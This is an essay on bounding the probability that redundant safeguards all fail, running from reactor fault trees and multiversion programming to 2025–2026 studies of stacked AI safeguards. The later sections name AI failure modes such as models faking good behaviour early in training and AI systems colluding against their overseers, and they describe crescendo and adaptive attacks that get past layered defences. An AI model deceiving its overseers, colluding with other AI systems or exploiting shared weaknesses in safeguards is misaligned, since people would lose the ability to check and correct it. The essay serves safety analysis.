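| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| Smallest single rate | 0.01 | 10,000 |

At a beta of 0.1, the midpoint estimate is too low by a factor of ten. Beta is a better basis than the midpoint because it comes from actual joint failures, but it requires years of records on similar equipment.

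### Programs written apart

Running the same program on three computers protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy has the same mistake. In the 1970s software engineers proposed multiversion programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. They hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes, so that the programs would fail independently and engineers could multiply their failure rates.

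In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

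The versions were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas about 130 would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence.

Given only the separate failure rates, the number of inputs on which more than one version failed could be anything from 0 to 9,306. The upper limit holds because each such input requires a failure by at least one version other than the worst, and those versions failed 9,306 times in total. The observed count is about 13% of this limit, and the count expected under independence is a little over 1% of it.

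Versions from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so copying does not explain the result. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers went wrong in the same places. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application. They concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than independence predicts, not that they are useless.

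### Why OR gates caused no such trouble

The same experiment also shows that dependence matters little at an OR gate. Suppose a system fails if any one of the 27 versions fails. Adding up the versions' failures gives 18,962 per million inputs, and assuming independence gives about 18,800. At least one version actually failed on 16,461 inputs. The independence assumption therefore overestimated OR-gate failures by about 14%, though it underestimated joint failures in the same data by a factor of ten.

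Engineers had always added small probabilities at OR gates because it was easy. The sum happens to be the upper end of the dependence-free interval, so adding could overstate the gate's probability but never understate it. Multiplying at an AND gate could understate the probability by a factor of 10,000, as with the three events at 0.01.

Missing inputs did cause trouble at OR gates. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that many rare events can together be rather likely. A hundred routes to an accident, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, add up to as much as 1 in 100, even though an analyst might drop any one of them as negligible. Each shared cause that an analyst identifies, such as the empty air tank, becomes another input to an OR gate. If nobody identifies it, the tree still multiplies the valves' failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

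## 1989 to 2004: bounding whole trees when the rates are uncertain too

Boole's and Fréchet's limits require exact values for the separate rates. Reactor analysts never had these, because they estimated a pump's failure rate, for example, from a limited number of tests. The 1978 reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study wanted analysts to carry bounds through a calculation instead of best estimates. To do that, analysts needed rules that accept ranges as inputs, and a way to pass the results from gate to gate up to the top event.

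Hailperin, who had restated Boole's problem as a linear program, also proved that ranges for the separate rates determine a narrowest possible range for any combination of AND, OR and NOT, and that linear programming finds it. *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, Williamson's 1989 doctoral thesis in electrical engineering, combined these results with Fréchet's. Williamson had set out to do ordinary arithmetic with random quantities, and found that dependence between them caused more difficulty than the numerical work. In 2004 Ferson and colleagues turned the bounds into a working method for fault trees in a report for Sandia National Laboratories.

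### The rule for ranges

Suppose the rate of each of n events lies somewhere between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, which can differ from event to event. If nothing is known about dependence, then

- P(all of them occur) lies in [max(0, Σl − (n − 1)), min u]
- P(at least one occurs) lies in [max l, min(1, Σu)]

When the rates are exact, raising one of them never lowers any of the four ends. The smallest value of each lower end therefore comes from setting every rate to its lower limit l, and the largest value of each upper end comes from setting every rate to its upper limit u.

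The intervals are still the narrowest possible. The arrangements of misses on a line that reach the ends for exact rates also reach them when the rates are at their limits. Flipping a biased coin to choose between the two extreme arrangements again gives any value in between. Each event's rate is then a weighted average of its l and its u, so it stays inside its range.

The upper bound on an AND gate's probability is the smallest of its components' upper limits, which may not belong to the component with the best record. Suppose one safeguard missed nothing in a small test, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 14%, while another missed 4% in a large test and has a range of 3% to 5%. The pair's joint miss rate is then at most 5%, the upper limit for the second safeguard.

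### Two events under four assumptions

Ferson and colleagues give an example in which one event has a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and another between 0.00025 and 0.00035. Under perfect dependence, the events overlap as much as their rates allow, so the rarer one occurs only when the other does.

| Assumption about dependence | Both occur (AND) | At least one occurs (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | [0.000000375, 0.000000875] | [0.0017496, 0.0028491] |
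| Perfect dependence | [0.00025, 0.00035] | [0.0015, 0.0025] |
| Positive dependence | [0.000000375, 0.00035] | [0.0015, 0.0028491] |
| No assumption | [0, 0.00035] | [0.0015, 0.00285] |

The OR gate's upper end changes little. Its highest value in the table is 14% above its lowest, and only perfect dependence changes its first three digits. The AND gate's upper end is 400 times higher under perfect dependence than under independence, and its lower end is 667 times higher.

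More precise rates would narrow the OR interval much more than the AND interval. If the two probabilities were known to be exactly 0.002 and 0.0003, the midpoints of their ranges, the OR interval with no assumption about dependence would shrink from [0.0015, 0.00285] to [0.002, 0.0023], and its ratio width would fall from 1.9 to 1.15. The AND interval would shrink only from [0, 0.00035] to [0, 0.0003]. For any OR gate, the ratio width is at most n times max u / max l, so when the largest rate is well measured, the limit is again close to n.

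### Knowing only the sign of the dependence

Analysts often know more than nothing about dependence but less than a number. If two pumps come from one factory and one crew repairs them, an analyst can reasonably say that they fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Williamson proposed using this knowledge to tighten the limits for two events. Combined with ranges, positive dependence gives

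- P(A and B) in [l₁ × l₂, min(u₁, u₂)]
- P(A or B) in [max(l₁, l₂), 1 − (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)]

As with exact rates, the lower end of the AND interval rises to the independence product and the upper end does not change. In the example, the AND gate's ratio width becomes finite but is still 933, and the OR gate's upper end falls by about 0.03%.

Negative dependence would lower the AND gate's upper end, from 0.00035 to 0.000000875 in the example. Ferson and colleagues suggest it might hold when one of two redundant safety systems always starts first, so that one wears out while the other stays fresh. An analyst needs a specific reason like this to assume negative dependence, because assuming it wrongly would hide most of the risk.

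With three or more events, positive dependence between every pair does not guarantee that the probability of all of them occurring is at least the independence product. Suppose safeguards A, B and C each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful attempts, and each pair misses a different 50 attempts together. Each pair then misses five times as many attempts together as expected under independence, but no attempt gets past all three, compared with 1 in 1,000 under independence. To use the rule step by step, a miss by C must also be positively dependent with the combined event "A and B both miss". That condition fails here because C catches all 50 of the attempts that A and B both miss.

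Even exact independence between every pair of events does not determine the probability that all of them occur. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) derives the narrowest limits for events that are independent two at a time. For three or more such events, each with a probability of at most one half, the lower limit on the probability that all of them occur is zero.

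Their upper limit for an OR gate with pairwise independent events is the sum of the rates minus the largest rate times the sum of the others, or 1 if that is smaller. For three events at 0.1 it is 0.28, compared with 0.3 when nothing is known about dependence and 0.271 under full independence. They prove that Boole's upper limit is never more than 4/3 times theirs, so pairwise independence can lower it by at most a quarter. It lowers the upper limit for an AND gate much more. Three events cannot all occur more often than two of them do, so for the same three events the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which is still ten times the 0.001 under full independence.

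*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on chains of AI agents, gives an example where the pairwise rates are known exactly. Three components each succeed with probability 0.6, and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.465, where independence would give 0.36. The probability that all three succeed is then between 0.330 and 0.465. To get the lower bound, note that the first component succeeds in 0.6 of all cases. It succeeds together with the second in 0.465 of all cases, and together with the third in 0.465, so all three must succeed in at least 0.465 + 0.465 − 0.6 = 0.330. A standard model that attributes the dependence to one hidden factor gives 0.392, but the single and pairwise rates would be the same if the true value were 0.330.

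### Calculating gate by gate

An analyst can bound a whole tree by starting with the lowest gates. The rule for ranges gives an interval for each gate, which becomes an input to the gate above, and so on up to the top event. If the tree is correct and the input ranges contain the true rates, the final interval contains the true probability, because each gate's interval covers every kind of dependence and the next gate's rule covers every rate inside that interval. Ferson and colleagues put the work at about four calculations per input.

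If each event appears only once in the tree, the final interval is also the narrowest possible, because separate branches share no events and their outcomes can overlap in any way their probabilities permit. The interval can still be wide. Williamson took that width as a warning about how much uncertainty assuming independence hides, not as an argument against bounds.

The trouble starts when an event appears in several branches. Suppose a system fails if a shared battery and pump 1 both fail, or if the battery and pump 2 both fail. The battery fails with probability 0.01 and each pump with probability 0.1. Each AND gate gives [0, 0.01], and the OR gate above them gives [0, 0.02]. But the system cannot fail unless the battery does, so the true upper limit is 0.01. The calculation has counted the battery's failures twice, as if they could fall on different occasions in the two branches. (An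 AI harm tree has the same problem when one safeguard protects several routes.)

Rewriting the tree can remove the repetition. "Battery and pump 1, or battery and pump 2" means the same as "battery, and at least one pump". The OR gate for the pumps gives [0.1, 0.2], and the AND gate with the battery gives [0, 0.01].

Some trees have no such form. Suppose a system fails if at least two of its three pumps fail, and each pump fails with probability 0.1. Combining the three pairs gate by gate gives an upper limit of 0.3. Rewriting the tree as "A and either B or C, or else both B and C" lowers it to 0.2. The best possible limit is 0.15, because the three pump failure probabilities sum to 0.3 and every system failure involves at least two pump failures. The three safeguards that shared their misses in pairs reach this limit, since at least two of them missed on 150 of the 1,000 attempts. Williamson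 discusses a similar expression of Hailperin's for three events and attributes the excess width to the repeated events, although he notes that repetition does not always cause it.

NOT gates can make the excess obvious. An event A either happens or does not, so "A or not A" has probability 1. Jacob, Dubois and colleagues point out in *Estimating Probability of Failure of a Complex System Based on Partial Information* that the gate-by-gate method gives only an interval containing 1. If A has probability 0.3, the interval is [0.7, 1].

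Interval arithmetic can also give too wide a range when a rate appears more than once in a formula. For independent events, P(A or B) = a + b − ab. If a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.8, interval arithmetic on that formula gives [0.16, 1.44], because it combines a high a in one place with a low a in another. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) contains each rate once and gives the correct [0.64, 0.96]. When a formula can't be rewritten this way, Ferson and colleagues suggest cutting each range into small pieces, calculating with each combination of pieces and taking the union of the results. The union always contains the true range and usually narrows as the pieces get smaller. Sampling random values from the ranges can instead give too narrow a result, because it can miss the extremes.

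### Why the best limits are hard to find

Hailperin's linear program always gives the narrowest interval, but it needs one unknown for each combination of events occurring and not occurring. Three events need 8 unknowns, and twenty need more than a million.

Finding the best limits is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Jacob and colleagues give a short proof using one of those problems, deciding whether a logical formula can be true at all. They treat the formula as a tree and let every event's probability lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The upper limit on the top event's probability is then 1 if some combination of events makes the formula true, and 0 if none does. A fast method that always found the best limit would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly.

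This proof needs NOT gates, since a tree with only AND and OR gates always produces its top event when every basic event occurs. Large trees can still be hard to compute without NOT gates. Ferson and colleagues cite Rosenthal's 1975 result that computing the top event's probability is NP-hard when branches share events.

A method between the two extremes keeps limits on each intermediate result and on every pair of them. At each gate it solves a small linear program with eight unknowns. Jacob and colleagues report that the number of estimates grows with the square of the number of gates, and that the method gives the correct answer of 1 for "A or not A". Keeping limits on triples narrows the result further, but the work grows with the cube of the number of gates.

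### The pressure tank

Ferson and colleagues show the whole method on a tree from the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*. A pump fills a tank with compressed air. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens, which makes relay K2 cut the motor's current. If pumping continues for 60 seconds, a timer relay makes relay K1 shut the system down. The tank can rupture in three ways:

- Top event: the tank ruptures during pumping (OR gate)
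  - the tank itself fails at a pressure it should withstand
  - relay K2 fails
  - both ways of stopping the pump fail (AND gate)
    - the pressure switch fails
    - the backup shutdown fails (OR gate over the start switch, relay K1 and the timer relay)

Per 100,000 demands, the tank fails 0.5 times, the pressure switch and the timer relay 10 times each, and the other three components 3 times each. The table combines inputs two at a time, moving up the tree, in the same units. The last column replaces the exact rates with ranges of 0.45 to 0.55 for the tank, 5 to 15 for the pressure switch and timer relay, and 2.5 to 3.5 for the others.

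| Gate | Independence, exact rates | No assumption, exact rates | No assumption, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 or timer relay | 13 | [10, 13] | [5, 18.5] |
| Start switch or the above | 16 | [10, 16] | [5, 22] |
| Pressure switch and the above | 0.0016 | [0, 10] | [0, 15] |
| K2 or the above | 3 | [3, 13] | [2.5, 18.5] |
| Tank or the above | 3.5 | [3, 13.5] | [2.5, 19.05] |

No component appears twice, so these are the best possible limits. Nearly all the uncertainty due to unknown dependence comes from the single AND gate, where the upper end is more than 6,000 times the value under independence. If we assume independence there and nothing at the OR gates, the interval for the top event is [3, 3.5]. If we assume independence at the OR gates and nothing at the AND gate, it is [3.5, 13.5].

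The top event's upper end is still less than four times its independence value of 3.5. Almost all of that 3.5 comes from K2 and the tank, each of which can cause a rupture alone. Without those two routes, the top event would be the AND gate, with an independence value of 0.0016 and an upper end of 10.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, recalculated the tree with the same ranges. The top event lies between 2.95 and 4.05 per 100,000 under independence, and between 2.5 and 19.05 with no assumption about dependence, as in the table. Uncertain rates alone give a ratio width of 1.4, unknown dependence alone gives 4.5, and the two together give 7.6.

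### A correlation of 0.15

An analyst can also assume some amount of correlation, between independence and no assumption. Ferson and colleagues tried this on the tank by treating K1 and the timer relay as perfectly dependent, assuming nothing about K2, and giving the pressure switch and the backup a correlation of 0.15. With exact rates, the result was narrow, from 3.499 to 3.504 per 100,000. When the rates were ranges, it was 2.9 to 4.1, about the same as under independence.

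Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also used a correlation of 0.15 at the AND gate and got 2.95 to 6.55, but the two groups measured correlation differently. Ferson and colleagues used a formula by Frank, in which a correlation of 0.15 leaves the joint probability of such rare events close to the product of their separate probabilities. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues used the ordinary correlation between events scored 0 or 1. With the exact rates, an ordinary correlation of 0.15 makes the pressure switch and the backup fail together about 1,300 times as often as they would if they were independent. A correlation of 0.15 at an AND gate of rare events therefore means little unless the analyst also states the formula, while the upper end of 10 requires no choice of formula.

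### Dependence between the estimates

A second kind of dependence appears when analysts describe an uncertain rate with a probability distribution instead of a range. Ferson and Sentz point out that two events can be independent while the information about their rates is not. If a laboratory estimates the failure rates of two relays using tests that are too gentle, both estimates will be too low, even if the relays never fail for a common reason.

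This question arises with distributions but not with ranges, whose upper ends are calculated with every rate at its upper limit. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues found that, with distributions, assumptions about the estimates can affect the result as much as assumptions about the events.

They also recalculated the tank after replacing the three relays' ranges with probability boxes, which are upper and lower limits on a whole distribution, to find how likely the rupture probability was to meet a requirement of at most 10 per 100,000. If the failures are independent, that likelihood is between 0.969 and 1. With no assumption about how the failures depend on each other, it is between 0 and 1.

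## 2025 and 2026: from multiplying AI safeguard rates to bounding them

By 2025, it was standard advice in AI safety to stack safeguards, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* recommended. Google DeepMind appealed to this idea, known as defence in depth, in its approach to misuse, and OpenAI listed it among its core safety principles. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept the advice but point out that its value depends on whether the safeguards fail under the same conditions. They knew of no earlier study devoted to that question for AI.

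Their example compares one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, which makes the stack ten times as likely to fail as the single technique. The first value is the independence product, and the second, a billion times larger, is the upper end of the dependence-free interval.

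### Seven techniques and their shared failure modes

Dung and Mai studied alignment techniques, which aim to make a model's own behavior safe, and left out monitoring and other outside controls. They compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Cost: developers will not or cannot accept the loss of performance that the technique causes.
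- Capability growth: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Early deception: models learn to fake good behavior early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
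- Dangerous generalization: good behavior learned in training breaks down in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards what they prefer | Capability growth, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalization |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | The same five and collusion |
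| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalization (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, dangerous generalization |
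| Scientist AI | The model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost (capability growth and collusion unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for weak models, then train a stronger model on the results | Cost, dangerous generalization |

The last two rows may be too favorable, because in their discussion Dung and Mai also count capability growth against Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion.

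The first three techniques in the table, which fit today's training methods most easily, share five failure modes. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalization. In a harm tree, dangerous generalization would sit beside the AND gate over those six, like the empty air tank at Browns Ferry. If it defeated all six whenever it occurred, a stack of them would fail at least as often as it occurred.

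Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and give no probabilities for the entries. Shared conditions are a reason to expect positive dependence, and that expectation does not justify lowering the upper end of the AND interval.

They recommend that researchers often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions. Suppose a first layer misses 2% of attempts. If a second layer misses 5%, including everything the first one misses, both layers miss 2% of attempts. If the second layer instead misses 20%, independently of the first, both miss only 0.4%. Testing the layers separately would give the interval [0, 2%] for the joint miss rate of either pair, so only testing them together would show the advantage of the weaker but different layer.

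### A shared cause that more layers cannot remove

In 2026 several writers proposed fixes for the independence product. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes a control system for AI services that combines several detectors with output checks, signed release records and a way to roll back faulty versions. Eslamimehr gives both the smallest single miss rate and the independence product as limits on the detectors' joint miss rate. He treats independence as a goal, because layers that share training data, a base model, a list of forbidden topics or infrastructure fail together.

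A third formula covers the cases in between. Suppose that a shared degradation is present with probability at most γ, and that without it the layers miss independently, at rates of at most ε1, ε2, …, εn. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε1 × ε2 × … × εn.

The first term assumes the worst case, in which every layer misses whenever the degradation is present. The second term is the ordinary product for the remaining attempts. With γ at 1% and every ε at 10%, the limit is 1.99% for two layers, 1.10% for three and 1.001% for five. Adding layers brings the limit closer to 1% but never below it.

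This is a simpler form of the shared-cause formula from the 1975 reactor study, and it has the same practical difficulty, because someone has to find γ. Eslamimehr treats γ as something operators must measure, partly through red-team exercises, in which people attack the system on its owner's behalf.

Eslamimehr concludes that if γ is above the target for the joint miss rate, only reducing γ can help. This is true when the analyst knows each layer's miss rate only for attempts without the degradation. If the tests include degraded attempts, the joint rate also cannot exceed the smallest single-layer rate. For example, if γ is 1% and one layer misses 0.4% of all attempts, the joint rate is at most 0.4%. That layer must stop at least 60% of the degraded attempts, so the shared cause does not reliably make it fail.

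For two layers, Eslamimehr also gives the exact joint rate in terms of the correlation ρ between the misses, each scored 1 or 0:

P(both miss) = ε1ε2 + ρ√(ε1(1 − ε1)ε2(1 − ε2)).

If each layer misses 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%. The two judges in Yang's tests that each missed 10.5% and jointly missed 5.2% had a correlation of about 0.43.

### An interpolation that can leave the interval

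In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) designed a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and estimated how often a crescendo attack, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, would get past four of the layers. The estimates, drawn from the literature, were 0.30 for a filter that classifies intent, 0.15 for a tracker that follows the whole conversation, 0.20 for an anomaly detector and 0.05 for human review. Their product is 0.00045, or 0.045%.

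Patil warns that the filter, tracker and detector all rely on understanding language and may fail together, and replaces the product with

P = (independence product)^(1−ρ) × (rate of the "worst layer")^ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. The paper does not define the worst layer. The usual meaning would be the layer that attackers get past most often, here the filter at 0.30. The other candidate is the strongest layer, human review at 0.05. The table applies the formula both ways and adds the figures that Patil reports.

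| ρ | Formula with 0.30 | Formula with 0.05 | Patil's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.47% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% | not given |

Whatever the dependence among these four layers, the probability that all of them fail lies in [0, 5%]. With 0.30 as the worst layer's failure rate, the formula exceeds 5% once ρ is above about 0.72. Patil's own 8.2% is also impossible. The reported figures do not follow from the formula under either reading. Even a worst layer that stopped nothing would give only 0.45% at ρ = 0.3 and 2.1% at ρ = 0.5, less than the 0.8% and 3.5% in the table.

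With 0.05 as the worst layer, the formula stays inside the interval. At ρ = 0.5 it equals the geometric midpoint used in the 1975 reactor study, so the 1978 reviewers' objection applies to it. The exponent ρ is also not an ordinary correlation. If two layers each miss 1% and their misses have an ordinary correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss about 0.5%, but the formula gives 0.1%.

Patil offers a second limit, which multiplies the independence product by a factor that grows with the amount of information two layers share. This limit is far too low when the overlap is large. For two identical layers that each miss 10%, it gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 10%. For the four CivicShield layers, it cannot exceed 0.096%, even if every pair shares all its information.

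Patil justifies the 0.05 for human review by saying that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases. If reviewers see only those cases, the last factor in the chain rule is 1 instead of 0.05. The independence product then rises twentyfold, to 0.9%, and the upper end of the interval becomes 15%, the tracker's rate.

### Two copies of one model

Each of these formulas needs a number for the dependence, and Bhardwaj and colleagues measured one. They built pairs of AI agents and gave them 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as order arithmetic, refund decisions and checks on transaction limits. The first agent did its part and passed the result to the second. Code, rather than another model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The team fixed its hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

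The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of it, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pair ran 6,000 missions. When both agents were Mistral Small, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%.

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both, if independent | Both, at most | Both, as counted |
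|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 37.2% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 36.9% | 33.1% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the pairings using the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio would be 1 if the failures were independent. It was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for two different models from one company and 107 for models from different companies. Replacing the copy with a different model lowered the ratio significantly, both here and in two other arrangements of agents. Once the models differed, changing the company had no consistent effect, contrary to one of the team's registered hypotheses.

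Those ratios make the different models look much more independent than the table does. If the two agents were redundant safeguards, the relevant comparison would be between the joint rate and its upper end. The joint rate is 98% of the upper end for two copies, 97% for two Mistral models and 90% for models from different companies. The smaller Mistral model failed alone on many missions, which lowers the odds ratio, but it would have been almost useless as a backup because it also failed on nearly every mission that defeated its partner.

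An agent may fail simply because it receives a bad handoff. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation, because the pattern was the same in the two other arrangements, where agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. One pair of agents ran the same model throughout, whatever the rest of the group ran, and both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions that at least one of them failed. The replacement models were both different and weaker, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

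Failures were common in this test, so the independence product for the two copies was wrong by a factor of only 2.5. The error was larger in a smaller run where failures were rare. Grok 4.5, the first agent, failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33 and on 80 others. The joint failure rate of 1.7% equals the upper end of the interval and is about 17 times the independence product. This run also used a handoff, so bad input may have caused some of the second agent's failures, and 33 joint failures is a small sample.

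### Safe for a chain, unsafe for a backup

The product errs in opposite directions for chains and for redundant systems, and Bhardwaj and colleagues prove it with covariance. For two events, the covariance is the probability that both occur minus the product of their separate probabilities. Let the agents succeed with probabilities p1 and p2, and let c be the covariance of their successes. Then

- P(both succeed) = p1p2 + c
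- P(both fail) = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + c

The same c appears in both lines because failure is 1 minus success. Subtracting two quantities from 1 reverses the direction in which each moves, so they still move together to the same extent.

If c is positive, a chain succeeds more often than the product of its success rates, so the product is a conservative estimate. But a redundant pair fails more often than the product of its failure rates. With two copies of one model, c was 0.216. Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with 38.1% under independence, and both failed on 36.3%, compared with 14.6%.

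An operator who does not know the sign of c has only the dependence-free interval. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a chain of four stages that each succeed with probability 0.75. The probability that all four succeed is between 0 (4 × 0.75 − 3) and 0.75. They describe this kind of guarantee as "right and useless", which is true for someone who has to promise that the chain works.

The same limits are more useful to someone estimating harm. The chain fails if any of its four stages fails (an OR gate), and the probability of this is between 0.25 and 1. The upper limit is four times the lower, a factor equal to the number of stages. The probability under independence is 0.68, so the true probability is at most 1.5 times that.

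Now suppose only the gate changes, so that the four components, with the same rates, are redundant safeguards that each stop 75% of attempts. The probability that all four miss is between 0 and 0.25. Multiplying the miss rates as if the safeguards were independent gives 0.0039, so the true rate could be up to 64 times that product.

### Measuring overlaps instead of fitting a model

To narrow the interval, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often groups of agents succeed together and applied Boole's linear program to the results. In their test, four copies of one model worked on the same 717 missions, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The individual success rates and the six pairwise rates alone bound that figure between 50.8% and 55.7%. Adding the four rates for groups of three narrows the range to 52.7% to 53.4%.

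Those ranges treat the measured rates as exact. After allowing for sampling error, the guaranteed minimum was 24.6% from single and pairwise rates, and 41.2% when rates for groups of three were added. In this case the team could count how often all four succeeded, but the method is for systems whose parts have run together in pairs or threes and never all at once. The same program can bound the probability that every safeguard in a stack misses.

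Fitting a standard model of dependence can give false confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated the three components described earlier, for which a one-factor model predicts a joint success rate of 0.392, although the true value was 0.330. They then used the model to calculate a minimum success rate that should be correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the margin around 0.392 and pushed the minimum above the true value. The minimum from the linear program was correct in every trial.

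### The dependence duality theorem

For more than two components, the covariance argument needs association, the condition that Esary and Proschan used in 1970. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, states the result for both gates as a "dependence duality" theorem. If the failures of n components are associated, then

- P(at least one fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)
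- P(all fail) ≥ p1 × p2 × … × pn

where the p's are now failure probabilities. Association means that any two scores that never fall when more components fail have a covariance of zero or more.

The proof adds one component at a time. The event "the first k components all fail" can only become true as more components fail. Its covariance with the failure of the next component is therefore not negative, so the probability that all k + 1 fail is at least the probability that the first k fail times the probability that the next one fails. Repeating this step gives the second line of the theorem, and applying the same argument to successes gives the first.

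Li gives an example in which pairwise rates don't determine the overall failure probabilities. Three steps each fail with probability 0.5, and each pair fails together with probability 0.27, compared with 0.25 under independence. These figures are consistent with a 0.73 probability that at least one step fails and a 0.04 probability that all three fail, but also with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.27. The values under independence, 0.875 and 0.125, lie between them. Even with the pairwise rates known, the probability for the OR gate (at least one step fails) is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 in this example, and the probability for the AND gate (all three fail) by a factor of almost 7.

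The theorem came from work on AI systems that monitor computer networks. In Li's tests, a language model first classified a piece of network traffic, for example as an attack that floods a server, and then identified the attack's variant. At each stage the system produced a set of candidate labels, calibrated to contain the right one at a chosen rate. A stage failed if the right label was missing, and the whole process failed if either stage did, so the stages formed an OR gate.

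Across six models and two collections of traffic, the average correlation between the two stages' failures was 0.298, but correlations ranged from −0.042 to 0.049 on one collection and from 0.145 to 0.780 on the other. If two stages each fail 5% of the time and their failures have the average correlation, at least one fails on 8.3% of cases, 15% less often than the 9.75% expected under independence. Both fail on 1.67% of cases, 6.7 times as often as the 0.25% expected under independence. Li calculated the figure for both stages failing as an illustration and did not test a redundant system.

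Li then looked for the source of the dependence by pairing the stages in three ways. On the collection with the strong correlations, the average was 0.513 when one model did both stages, 0.509 when two different models did them, and 0.006 when Li shuffled the cases so that the two stages no longer received the same ones. Some traffic was hard for every model, and using one model for both stages did not measurably increase the correlation.

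Bhardwaj and colleagues did find that sharing a model matters. Their test differs from Li's in ways that could explain this, since Li's two stages answered different questions and used separately trained add-ons to the model. Both tests indicate that using a different model does not remove the dependence that comes from hard cases. Knight and Leveson had found the same with programs from two universities.

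The way a test defines failure can also create apparent dependence. In an earlier version of Li's experiment, the second label was another name for the first, so a mistake at one stage was automatically a mistake at the other. The average correlation was 0.78, which Li at first attributed to the models. Two safeguards scored against the same list of forbidden topics could similarly appear dependent if the list misclassifies a request.

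Rare joint failures take many attempts to measure. Li proves that a tester needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure, where p is the joint failure rate. If two safeguards jointly miss 1 attempt in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts on which both ran.

### When the attempts come from people who adapt

The intervals and the two proofs hold for any set of attempts, provided that every rate refers to that set. The measured numbers are harder to generalize. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict their guarantees to the missions, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested. They drew the missions from fixed generators, and nobody changed a mission after seeing an agent handle it well. Their agents also failed on more than a third of missions, far more often than a company would accept from most safeguards. The agents were general models doing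 business tasks, and they differed less from one another than a refusal, a classifier and a human reviewer do.

An attacker who adapts changes the rates of the individual safeguards first. Patil cites a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Rates can also change greatly without an attacker. In Patil's simulation, four CivicShield layers caught 70.0% of the harmful requests that Patil had written in the style of a public test collection but only 47.0% of those in the collection itself. When Li calibrated classifiers on one collection of traffic and ran them on another, the candidate set never contained the right label, even for a model whose top answer was still correct in 78% of cases.

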